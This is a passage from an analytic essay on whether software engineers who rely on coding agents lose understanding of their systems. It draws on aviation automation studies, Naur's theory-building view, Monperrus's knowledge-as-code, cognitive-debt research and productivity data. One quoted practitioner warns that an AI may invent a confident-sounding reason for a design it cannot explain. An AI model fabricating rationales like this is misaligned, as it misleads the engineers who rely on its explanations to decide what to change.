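A simulator study gives a better idea of which abilities suffer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated planes. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with guidance from the flight director, and then by hand without it. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

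The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, though only two ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. With both off during the arrival, they strayed from just 1 of 48 assigned courses. Their speed control was rustier. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away while following the flight director, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally handles navigation and asked them to navigate by radio beacon, which they had all learned in training. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate the equipment. But 4 never set the course for the final approach, 3 descended below the minimum altitude on their charts, and 6 failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot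 finished without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong. Five didn't check the faulty altimeter against the others, which were working, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

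In the test closest to Flight 447, every speed display was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew into conditions that triggered the stall warning. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, as they should, but only 5 also increased thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half had between 4 and 13. All but one eventually diagnosed it, so most of them seem to have had the necessary knowledge but needed time to apply it. Knowledge is of little use as a reserve if a pilot needs two minutes to reach a conclusion and the plane leaves its safe range in one. Moses and Shamo's logic of human operators, discussed earlier with the log line, therefore limits how many inferences an operator can make at a given moment.

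Every two minutes or so, the researchers had asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along mentally while the automation flies may keep their skills better. If so, engineers who read an agent's work closely might keep theirs better too. But people whose minds wander might make more mistakes whether or not they have lost any skill.

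The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and it didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers. It therefore shows what they did poorly, but not whether they had ever done it better. An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), which Casner and colleagues describe, partly fills this gap. The researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations.

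*I think, therefore I hit*, a more recent study of cognitive performance in aviation, also assumes that people keep motor skills for years while cognitive skills fade much faster. It adds that physical tasks are often the easiest to automate, so pilots and drone operators are left with more of the planning, deciding and monitoring. They depend most on the skills that fade soonest. Software engineers have few physical skills to rely on. Tracing a fault through a payment service is cognitive work, much more like navigating without the computer than holding a plane level.

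Designers may also overlook this part of the work. Veitch and colleagues interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian ferries that can cross, and in one case dock, at the press of a few buttons. They also interviewed nine people who design or research such technology. The navigators saw themselves as the backup, ready to take over when needed. The designers included a human in their plans but gave little weight to that person's skill and judgment on the spot, except in the most controlled takeovers. These interviews can't show that anyone's skills had declined. But designers who expect only orderly takeovers are unlikely to prepare people for one like that on Flight 447.

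### How rare cases can outweigh an improvement

The aviation studies suggest that rare cases deserve separate attention, but they don't show how often engineers will face them or what they will miss. An example with invented numbers shows how much these cases could matter. It compares an engineer who knows her system well but has a mediocre agent with the same engineer some years later, when she knows less but has a better agent.

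| | Agent's error rate | Share of errors she catches | Cases in which an error escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases, before | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Ordinary cases, after | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Novel cases, before | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Novel cases, after | 50% | 30% | 35% |

The last column is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she misses. In ordinary cases before the change, it is 10% × 20% = 2%.

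Whether the pair has improved overall depends on how many cases are novel. If *n* is the share of novel cases, the overall rates of escaped errors are:

- before: 0.02(1 − *n*) + 0.10*n*
- after: 0.014(1 − *n*) + 0.35*n*

The pair does worse than before when the extra errors in novel cases exceed the errors avoided in ordinary ones, or 0.25*n* > 0.006(1 − *n*). This happens when *n* is above 0.006 ÷ 0.256, or about 2.3%. Each novel case adds 25 percentage points of risk, while each ordinary case removes only 0.6, so one novel case cancels out the reduction from about 42 ordinary ones.

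If a failure in a novel case is ten times as bad as one in an ordinary case, the condition becomes 2.5*n* > 0.006(1 − *n*). The threshold falls to 0.006 ÷ 2.506, or about 0.24% (roughly one case in 420).

This would be hard to see in a company's records. Suppose 1% of 10,000 changes are novel. The number of escaped errors falls from 208 to about 174, so a manager who counts them will report an improvement of about a sixth. But errors in novel cases have risen from 10 to 35. If each of those costs ten times as much as a routine one, the total cost has risen by nearly two-thirds. At the lower threshold of 0.24%, a team that makes 200 changes a month would see no novel cases in most months.

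The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Variation | Escaped errors in novel cases, before → after | Threshold at equal cost | Threshold at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% → 35% | 2.3% | 0.24% |
| Better agent errs in 25% of novel cases | 10% → 17.5% | 7.4% | 0.79% |
| Better agent errs in 10% of novel cases | 10% → 7% | none | none |
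| Engineer catches 40% of novel errors before and 15% after | 30% → 42.5% | 4.6% | 0.48% |
| Engineer still catches 80% of novel errors | 10% → 10% | none | none |

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent gets no better at novel cases. The engineer now misses 70% of errors, 3.5 times the 20% she used to miss. If the agent's error rate in novel cases also falls by a factor of 3.5, from 50% to about 14%, the pair does as well on them as before. Below that rate, the pair does better than before on every kind of case, however many are novel. Such an improvement is plausible, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on one class of research tasks doubled in seven months of 2026.

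But what counts as novel may also change. Once agents handle a kind of problem well, it becomes an ordinary case, and only the problems they still get wrong count as novel. The error rate in novel cases could then stay high even as those cases became rarer. That would still help the pair, but we would have to compare the new frequency of novel cases with the threshold.

The example also assumes that she catches the same share of errors in novel cases as in ordinary ones. If she was never very good at novel cases, she has less skill to lose, and the threshold rises. If she forgets only what she needs for ordinary cases and still catches 80% of novel errors, the improvement is real. That supports choosing carefully what to forget. But she would still have to recognize novel cases, which can be hard, since the log line that exposed card numbers looked ordinary.

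Her catch rate could fall even if she forgot nothing. A better agent probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain may be harder for anyone to find. To the extent that this explains the drop from 80% to 30%, studying the system again wouldn't reverse it.

So far I have compared the pair now with the pair before, which tests the performance claim. The reliance claim needs a different comparison, because an engineer could have the better agent and keep her knowledge. If she still caught 80% of errors, only 0.4% of ordinary cases and 10% of novel cases would end in an escaped error. Compared with that, letting her knowledge decline multiplies escaped errors by 3.5 in both kinds of case. So even if no case is ever novel, a pair that is much better than it used to be can still let through far more errors than it would if she had kept her knowledge.

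Keeping her knowledge also takes time. In 10,000 ordinary changes, it would prevent about 100 escaped errors. If each takes half an hour to fix, she shouldn't spend more than 50 hours staying in practice to prevent them. The case for spending more time depends on the errors that take longer to fix, or that nobody can fix.

### When the agent is gone

The calculation assumes that the agent is always available, but users can lose access suddenly. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government placed export controls on them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

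The episode shows that an agent can become unavailable within hours, for reasons unrelated to how well it works or whether the customer has paid. It isn't evidence that lost knowledge does harm, because nobody can have forgotten much about their own systems in the three days before the models disappeared. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that Anthropic expected to interrupt harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

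Customers could still fall back on the company's other models, which its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), said the order would not affect. But ten days later, several of those models had problems too. Anthropic's status report for 22 June 2026 lists simultaneous errors in five models, with recorded recoveries roughly 40 to 80 minutes after the company began investigating. Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) records another incident the next day, which affected the chat service, the coding agent and the connection that other companies' software uses. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) described June as a test of how much instability users would forgive. An engineer who planned to switch to another model from the same provider had a less reliable backup than she may have thought.

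Most outages are much shorter than the June suspension. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) reports 78 minutes of problems on 28 April 2026, including errors logging in to the coding agent. During an outage that August, a user quoted in Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API* expected people who had left agents running overnight to find their work undone in the morning. That's annoying, but a company can usually wait an hour for a new feature.

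An outage becomes dangerous when it coincides with another failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is unavailable 1% of the time and the payment service has 12 emergencies a year. If outages and emergencies are unrelated, the chance that at least one emergency falls within an outage is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11% a year. That risk is small enough for many companies to accept, especially if most outages are short.

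Often the two failures will be related. The payment service and the agent may run on the same cloud provider, or the company may cut its own network connection to contain a cyberattack. Losing both this way is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together for one reason. On Flight 447, the same ice crystals took away the speed readings, the autopilot and the protection against stalling. The engineer can learn very little about common-cause failures from the agent's average availability, because she is most likely to lose the agent when she needs it.

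### Where averages are enough

A defender of relying on the pair can accept all of this and reply that most software failures are less dangerous than an airliner's. If a recipe-sharing app starts sorting recipes in the wrong order, somebody restores yesterday's version and the users lose a few minutes. When failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, a pair that makes fewer mistakes overall is better, even if some of its rare mistakes are stranger than before. Insisting that an engineer understand every part of such an app would waste her time.

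Bainbridge allowed for this. Where shutting down a process is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. The hard cases are processes that somebody has to stabilize while they continue, such as an aircraft in flight. Her distinction suggests how to tell where the defender's reply works. It needs at least the following to be true:

- People can stop the system, or go back to an earlier version, without causing serious harm.
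- They can undo the consequences of a failure as well as the change that caused it.
- They will notice a failure before its costs have built up.
- The same failure is unlikely to strike many systems at once, when there would be too few people to repair them.

A throwaway script usually meets all four conditions. The payment service may meet the first, since a shop can stop taking orders for an hour. It fails the second, because deleting the log line takes a minute but doesn't retrieve card numbers already copied elsewhere. It may fail the third, since the log line caused no visible problem. The fourth is hard for any one company to judge, because thousands of companies may use the same agent and get the same mistake. Software that controls aircraft, power grids or hospital equipment will often fail the first.

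Human knowledge won't help in every case where averages aren't enough, because some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. Bainbridge thought that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An engineer's reserve of knowledge is most valuable when a failure is too serious to leave to averages but slow enough for a person to intervene.

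A company could keep a few experts for such failures and let everyone else forget. This takes less effort than maintaining overlapping knowledge, as a navigation team does, and it may work for problems that allow a day or two. But Bainbridge warned that a supervisor who waits to be called loses practice just as the operators do. He also arrives without having seen what led up to the emergency. The captain of Flight 447 returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The plane was already falling fast from close to its cruising altitude. To find out why, he would have had to question them about events they didn't understand themselves.

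## Can code, documents and agents hold the understanding of a program?

An engineer can keep less of this reserve in her own head if she can get the same understanding from the code, the documents or an agent when needed. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought she couldn't, but Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, thinks code is the best place for that understanding.

### What the original programmers knew

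Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is not the program. It is a *theory* in the programmers' minds of how the program deals with some part of the world. Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can:

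- explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world
- explain why each part is the way it is
- work out how to meet a new demand in a way that fits the existing design.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler that one group wrote and another wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the original group. But several of its major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. About ten years on, the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

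Naur concluded that the program text and its documentation could not convey the most important design ideas. But the documentation had discussed the neglected facilities at length, and the new group didn't see that the information applied. The text may have contained more than these capable readers got out of it. In Naur's other example, the people who diagnosed faults in a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories relied on years of experience and on the annotated program text. They couldn't think of any other document that would help.

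To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur also argued that nobody can, even in principle, write down the criteria for such resemblances, any more than for resemblances between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines. Someone who can recite Newton's laws but can't see that they apply to both pendulums and planets doesn't have Newton's theory.

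This was a strong argument against replacing programmers with a rulebook. It is weaker against a language model, which learns resemblance from examples rather than written criteria, much as people learn to recognize faces. An agent with the compiler's documentation might well have noticed the facilities that the new group missed. Since Ryle's standard concerns what someone can do, an agent that could explain, justify and extend the compiler would seem to have at least part of its theory. Naur would have disagreed, because he thought the theory was inseparable from human beings. An agent also can't recover a reason that the text neither states nor implies, however well it reads.

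### How a program dies

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, but its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory, as music students learn by playing under a teacher. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and preferred to let a new team discard the program and solve the problem afresh.

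Agents have made that last option easy, but Ginac argues that they have also made it useless. A new team used to gain a theory of the program by solving the problem itself. If an agent regenerates the program, the team gets new code without gaining a theory of it.

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had language models write design documents for existing software, then asked a coding agent to rebuild 29 Python libraries. The agent always got a description of the library's purpose and interface, along with some of its tests. Sometimes it also got the requirements and the architecture. These extra documents brought the new program's division into modules closer to the original, raising a similarity score from 0.54 to 0.63 out of 1. They made no significant difference to the share of the remaining tests that the new program passed (33.7% and 35.8%).

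So documents can convey some of a design that tests miss. The low pass rates are weaker evidence that documents can't convey the rest, because a model, rather than the original designers, wrote these documents from a map of each program's dependencies and a few project files.

A smaller program did better in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), which started from a 926-word specification of a coding agent. An existing agent built the program, and the new agent then built a working version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus concluded that the specification is the thing to keep, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time. But the specification could leave a lot out because current models have probably learned a lot about how coding agents work, and they can't have learned why one shop's payment service has an odd-looking check.

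### Knowledge without a knower

Later in 2026, in *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus quoted Naur's conclusion about the compiler and argued for the reverse. An agent begins each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the theory has to be kept outside the agent, mainly in the code. People can inspect code and machines can run and check it, which isn't possible with a theory in a programmer's head.

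Giere, who thought that only people know things, would object that code knows nothing. Monperrus avoids this objection by using Karl Popper's idea of objective knowledge, or "knowledge without a knower", which consists of claims and arguments in places such as journals and libraries. In this sense, a tide table contains knowledge even when nobody is reading it. Naur also appealed to Popper, but classed a programmer's theory among the objects in Popper's scheme that have no physical form. Monperrus and Naur disagree about whether anyone can write such a theory down.

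Popper's idea makes it easy to say that the knowledge is in the code. But it gives little support to the claim that the knowledge belongs to the pair, because the code would still contain it if the engineer and the agent both disappeared.

Monperrus compares code with speech, writing and the weights of language models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The comparison uses thirteen properties:

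| Property | Question | Speech | Writing | Model weights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Does the knowledge last when nobody has it in mind? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmissibility | Can people copy it without loss? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | Do competent readers recover the same content? | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Expressiveness | Can it state most of what we know? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
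| Inspectability | Can a reader find and read one piece of it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Editability | Can someone correct one piece and leave the rest alone? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Provenance | Is there a record of where each piece came from? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Composability | Can one piece build on another by referring to it? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Executability | Can it do what it describes without a human interpreter? | No | No | No | Yes |
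| Verifiability | Can a machine check it? | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reproducibility | Can anyone repeat the check later? | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Generativity | Is it also an instrument for finding things out? | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Scalability | Can people or machines produce and check it quickly? | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The best argument that code can hold understanding is that a machine can keep checking it. Monperrus gives a simplified example from radiotherapy. A program calculates the radiation dose that a treatment machine delivers at a given depth. It takes the rate at which water weakens the beam from a physics table, and the machine's output from a small program that read a detector in the beam. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. If the machine's output drifts, the test exposes the error, whereas a sentence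 in a manual would stay wrong until someone corrected it.

But code as a whole can have all thirteen properties even if some of the knowledge in it does not. Monperrus concedes that nobody can execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice. Code can express them only in comments, names and documentation, and no machine checks whether those are true. A comment that explains a safety margin is no easier to verify than a sentence in a manual. Putting the reasons Naur cared about most into code largely means writing them down in prose and storing that prose next to the code.

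### What the agents' records measure

Monperrus tested parts of this account on 29,260 *trajectories*, the logs of what agents did and saw in their sessions. All came from Monperrus's own agents between February and October 2026. The main results were:

- The agents wrote about 1.74 million lines, of which 80.6% were code or structured data. A quarter of the lines of code belonged to throwaway programs that the agents ran once to find something out.
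- In sessions with one widely used agent, 11.6% of the edits to saved code contained a distinctive number or name that had first appeared in the output of a program the agent ran. Comparing edits with the output of unrelated sessions produced such matches only 0.12% of the time.
- About a fifth of the saved lines of code were tests.
- Monperrus reran 400 of the agents' old commands. Only 109 of the reruns revealed anything about whether the world had changed, and in 78 of those (71.6%) the old answer still held.

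This is good evidence that agents learn things by running code and put some of what they learn into programs. It is much weaker evidence about understanding, because Monperrus counted a line as knowledge if it was in a file with the right extension, so the log line that exposed card numbers would count too. Edits containing observed values made up 27.9% of the edited lines. Monperrus treats this figure as a minimum, but the true share could be lower, because every line of an edit counts even if only one number in it came from an observation.

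There is also little evidence that the knowledge lasts. Agents had written 41 of the repositories entirely, and 33 of those had no tests. Of the other eight, five passed their tests, one skipped all its tests, and two couldn't run theirs in Monperrus's environment. The study covers prototypes by one researcher, who gives agents standing instructions to write tests. The study didn't assess whether a person or an agent could explain or modify any of these programs, which was Naur's standard.

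### What follows from forgetting

The premise that agents forget is mostly right. *Stratum* (Sehgal, 2026) describes agents that reread files, retry failed approaches and forget diagnoses they had established hours earlier.

Coding agents may have a rough model of the program while they work. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained simple statistical classifiers on the internal states of two models as they edited code. The classifiers could partly tell whether the current code would pass its tests, and they predicted the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance. This suggests that an agent's internal state contains more information about the program than the text it has produced so far. But the classifiers were trained to predict outcomes such as passing or failing, so they don't show that the agents represented the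 reasons for a design.

According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), two coding agents, Cline and Gemini CLI, can also save notes to files that later sessions load. These notes are outside the model, as Monperrus's argument requires, but they are mostly prose. An agent's forgetting is a reason to keep the theory outside the agent, but not specifically in code.

Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, concludes that on Naur's view the programmer has to build and carry the whole theory of the program, because a model doesn't learn during a session. Burke also describes a rival tradition, Donald Knuth's *literate programming*, in which programmers write code and an explanatory essay as one document because they think good prose can convey the theory. An agent's forgetfulness can't settle this dispute, because the agent could forget whether the theory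 was in the engineer's head, in the code or in an essay, or nobody had formed one.

### Borrowing against understanding

It might sometimes be worth building a program even if nobody has the theory of it. Vivek Haldar, who has worked as an engineer and a manager at startups, argues in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that calling this lack of understanding a "debt" makes it sound worse than it is. People take out mortgages to live in houses decades before they could pay for them in cash. A startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may reasonably write messy code now and clean it up later. Investors call debt *leverage* because it amplifies gains as well as losses. Haldar thinks engineers who don't understand their agents' code are using leverage too, and should ask how much they are taking on and whether they understand the risk.

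An agent that can explain code on demand strengthens this argument. The team can put off understanding a part of the program until it needs to change that part, and if the company drops the product first, the team never has to do that work. That seems like a reasonable choice for a recipe-sharing app.

But unlike a homeowner with a mortgage, a team can't look up how much it owes, and it may underestimate how much it doesn't understand. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher in Canada, cites a study by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. The debt may also harm someone other than the borrower, as when the shop gets its changes sooner and its customers have their card numbers exposed. And a team can clear this debt later only if it can still recover the missing understanding.

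### When good code isn't enough

Storey's position falls between Naur's and Monperrus's. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes three ways software can become hard to change. *Technical debt* is in the code, for example when hurried work leaves it tangled. *Cognitive debt* is in the people, who have lost some of their shared understanding of the system. *Intent debt* is in the records, which no longer explain, or never explained, the system's goals, constraints and reasons.

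Storey draws on Hutchins and accepts that nobody has to understand a whole system as long as the team understands enough between them. In a follow-up blog post, she says that the theory is spread over people, documentation, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. She therefore accepts much of the location claim. But she doesn't conclude that people can safely give up their share, because each part helps to maintain the others. Engineers who don't understand a system can't write down the reasons for its design, and newcomers need those reasons to understand it.

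A team can get into this position even if its agents write excellent code. In the post that brought the term "cognitive debt" into wider use, Storey (2026) describes a student team building a product quickly for a course. By week seven or eight, they couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one team with no comparison group, and Storey allows that the code may have been messy too, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from lost understanding.

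Her own experience is a clearer example of the problem. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) presents a tool that helps developers record what they were trying to do and why. In one evening of AI-assisted work on the tool, she made more than 20 sets of changes and recorded none of the reasons. One change gave each team in her course a separate site and database. The next day she had an AI assistant compare the recent changes with her records, and to her surprise it found that this decision contradicted an earlier one that she had never withdrawn. The records would have misled anyone who joined the project that day about what the code did.

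The assistant found the contradiction, but it had to ask her for the explanation. She answered some days later that the separate databases were a stopgap to save time, and that she planned to replace them with a single shared one. An agent can see from the code that there are several databases, but not whether it should build on them or get rid of them.

### Reasons, rejected options and duties

Engineers write down many of their reasons, but often outside the code. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons for 63 changes to five open-source Java projects. The short message attached to a change usually gave its goal. Why the change was needed and what the alternatives were appeared more often in bug reports and in discussions of the proposed change. No single kind of record reliably contained the full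 rationale.

For example, developers of OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, removed some code and wrote in the accompanying message that they were dropping support for a feature, but didn't explain why. A comment in the code mentioned a bug in one version of Android, and separate reports described the crashes it caused. One report also listed workarounds the developers had considered.

An agent with access to all these records can do much of the searching. Sun and colleagues' tool found 93.2% of the sentences that gave a goal, a need or an alternative, although only about half the sentences it picked were relevant. But such a tool can find only what somebody wrote down, and open-source developers tend to discuss their work in writing because they rarely share an office. If an engineer rejects a design over lunch or in an unsaved chat with an agent, there may be no record to find.

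Sehgal points out that even mid-size projects contain more text than the largest models can take in at once, so an agent has to choose what to read. Across 752 bug fixes, the typical fix changed only two files, which suggests that an agent needs little of the code if it picks the right part. But for 47% of the pairs of files that developers had changed together, Sehgal found no connection through the code's imports and tests. An agent would have to learn from the project's history, or from somebody's experience, that those files belong together.

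When the reason is missing, an agent may supply one. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, quotes one practitioner who warns that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason". An invented reason is worse than none if an engineer relies on it to decide whether to remove a check.

Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, calls missing goals and reasons the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce for their users. That seems slightly too strong, because an agent very likely knows, for example, that card numbers don't belong in logs, even if nobody at the shop wrote the rule down. But it can't have learned in training what the shop promised one large customer last year, or that a partner company's staff can read these logs. The agent may cover duties that apply to every shop, but it can't be relied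 on for those specific to this shop unless someone has recorded them or remembers them.

Readers also can't tell from code alone whether a behavior was a mistake or a decision. An agent that reads the code a month after the engineer approves the log line may assume that the service is meant to log whole payment requests, and write a test that requires it. In Monperrus's data, 19.1% of edits to tests contained a value that an agent had observed, against 9.5% of edits to other code. Such tests help detect changes, but if the behavior was wrong when the agent observed it, the test will fail when someone corrects the behavior.

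### An accurate map of last year's system

Ginac is more concerned with whether anyone's theory of the system is current than with where it is stored. Newcomers may never form a theory, and an experienced engineer's may go out of date, as happened with the duplicate charges. Ginac compares an outdated theory to a once-accurate map of a room where somebody has since moved the furniture.

With agents, experienced engineers stop working out changes at the same time as newcomers do, which Ginac considers the new part of the problem. In the plants Bainbridge described, people who had run the process by hand were still there to train their successors. The engineers who should be passing on the theory of a program now have an outdated one, so the program could die, in Naur's sense, even while its whole team is still employed.

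Experiments on learning with AI support the claim about newcomers, but Ginac cites no direct measurement of experienced engineers' knowledge going out of date. It is also unknown whether the two problems make each other worse.

An agent could have helped with the duplicate charges, because their cause was in the code. It might have compared the old and new retry logic and found within minutes that every retry now got a new key. But the engineer would have had to ask why customers were seeing duplicates, not just whether her check still worked.

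Ginac makes a prediction that could test this. Companies that rely more on agents should take longer to diagnose failures that nobody on the team understands. They should not take longer to notice those failures, because noticing depends on monitoring, and they won't necessarily have more defects. A fair comparison would have to match companies on factors such as system complexity and staff turnover. Researchers would also test the engineers' understanding without AI by asking them to explain part of the system, predict the effect of a change and find a planted fault.

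Nobody has run this study. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who describes a ten-minute fix becoming a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system, but this is an illustration of the prediction and not a measurement.

Ginac says that the prediction would fail if engineers at the companies that rely heavily on agents understood less but diagnosed unfamiliar failures just as quickly. Anyone who thinks the pair can know more while the engineer knows less should expect that result, because engineers would take the comprehension test alone but could investigate real failures with their agents. The result may well depend on the kind of failure. An agent can find the cause in the code if a retry gets the wrong key, but if a change breaks a promise that only a former colleague remembers, the code may look correct to both the engineer and the agent.

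## Does the pair do more than before, and more than the agent alone?

Ginac's proposed study would measure how well pairs of engineers and agents recover from failures, but researchers have so far mostly measured how much these pairs produce. A pair's capacity includes at least its output, the quality of its work over the following months and years, and its ability to recover when something breaks. The performance claim could be true of output without being true of the other two.

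### Twice as many changes

The most detailed field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging it makes them part of the program.

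The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from cutting the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

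AI's share of the increase is harder to estimate. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By their main estimate, AI use had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came with continued use, though this second part is less certain because productive developers also use more AI. The rest of the overall increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it, so the true multiplier could be anywhere between 1.46 and 2.09.

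This is strong evidence that engineers with agents can produce more than they used to. But the firm paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry.

When AI increases coding activity, the amount of finished software doesn't necessarily increase as much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

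One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, 36 of them spent writing code. If agents make the writing 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), that part takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77. The team can then make 100 ÷ 77, or about 1.3, releases in the time one used to take. The other 64 hours limit the overall speedup, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The 36 hours are an invented figure that fits the 30% increase in releases. Teams may also have put more into each release, in which case the 30% understates what they gained.

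An older randomized trial, by contrast, found that AI slowed developers down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran it in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed afterward that it had sped them up by about 20%. The tools have changed so much since then that this trial is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up, which estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had declined to take part or had held back tasks to avoid having to work without AI.

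That reluctance makes the performance claim harder to test, because fewer and fewer engineers will work alone, even for a study. In METR's latest assessment of agents, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the agents' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure too.

### Does the code hold up?

The extra code wasn't bad by the measures that He and colleagues had. If it had been, counting changes would be misleading. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature.

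These measures would miss the log line that exposed card numbers. As long as nobody noticed the problem, the change that added the line would count as merged and not reversed. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain, so the measures rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Meanwhile, people at the company were looking at less of the code:

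| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company kept up by letting AI tools do much of the reviewing. This may have been sensible, since a person who approves a change without comment may not have caught much anyway. But the company's output rose partly because its people checked a smaller share of it.

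Other projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes 2,135 open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organizations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so it may come mostly from a few people who submit many changes. At the company, too, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. Code seems to go unreviewed because there is too much of it, rather than because an AI wrote it.

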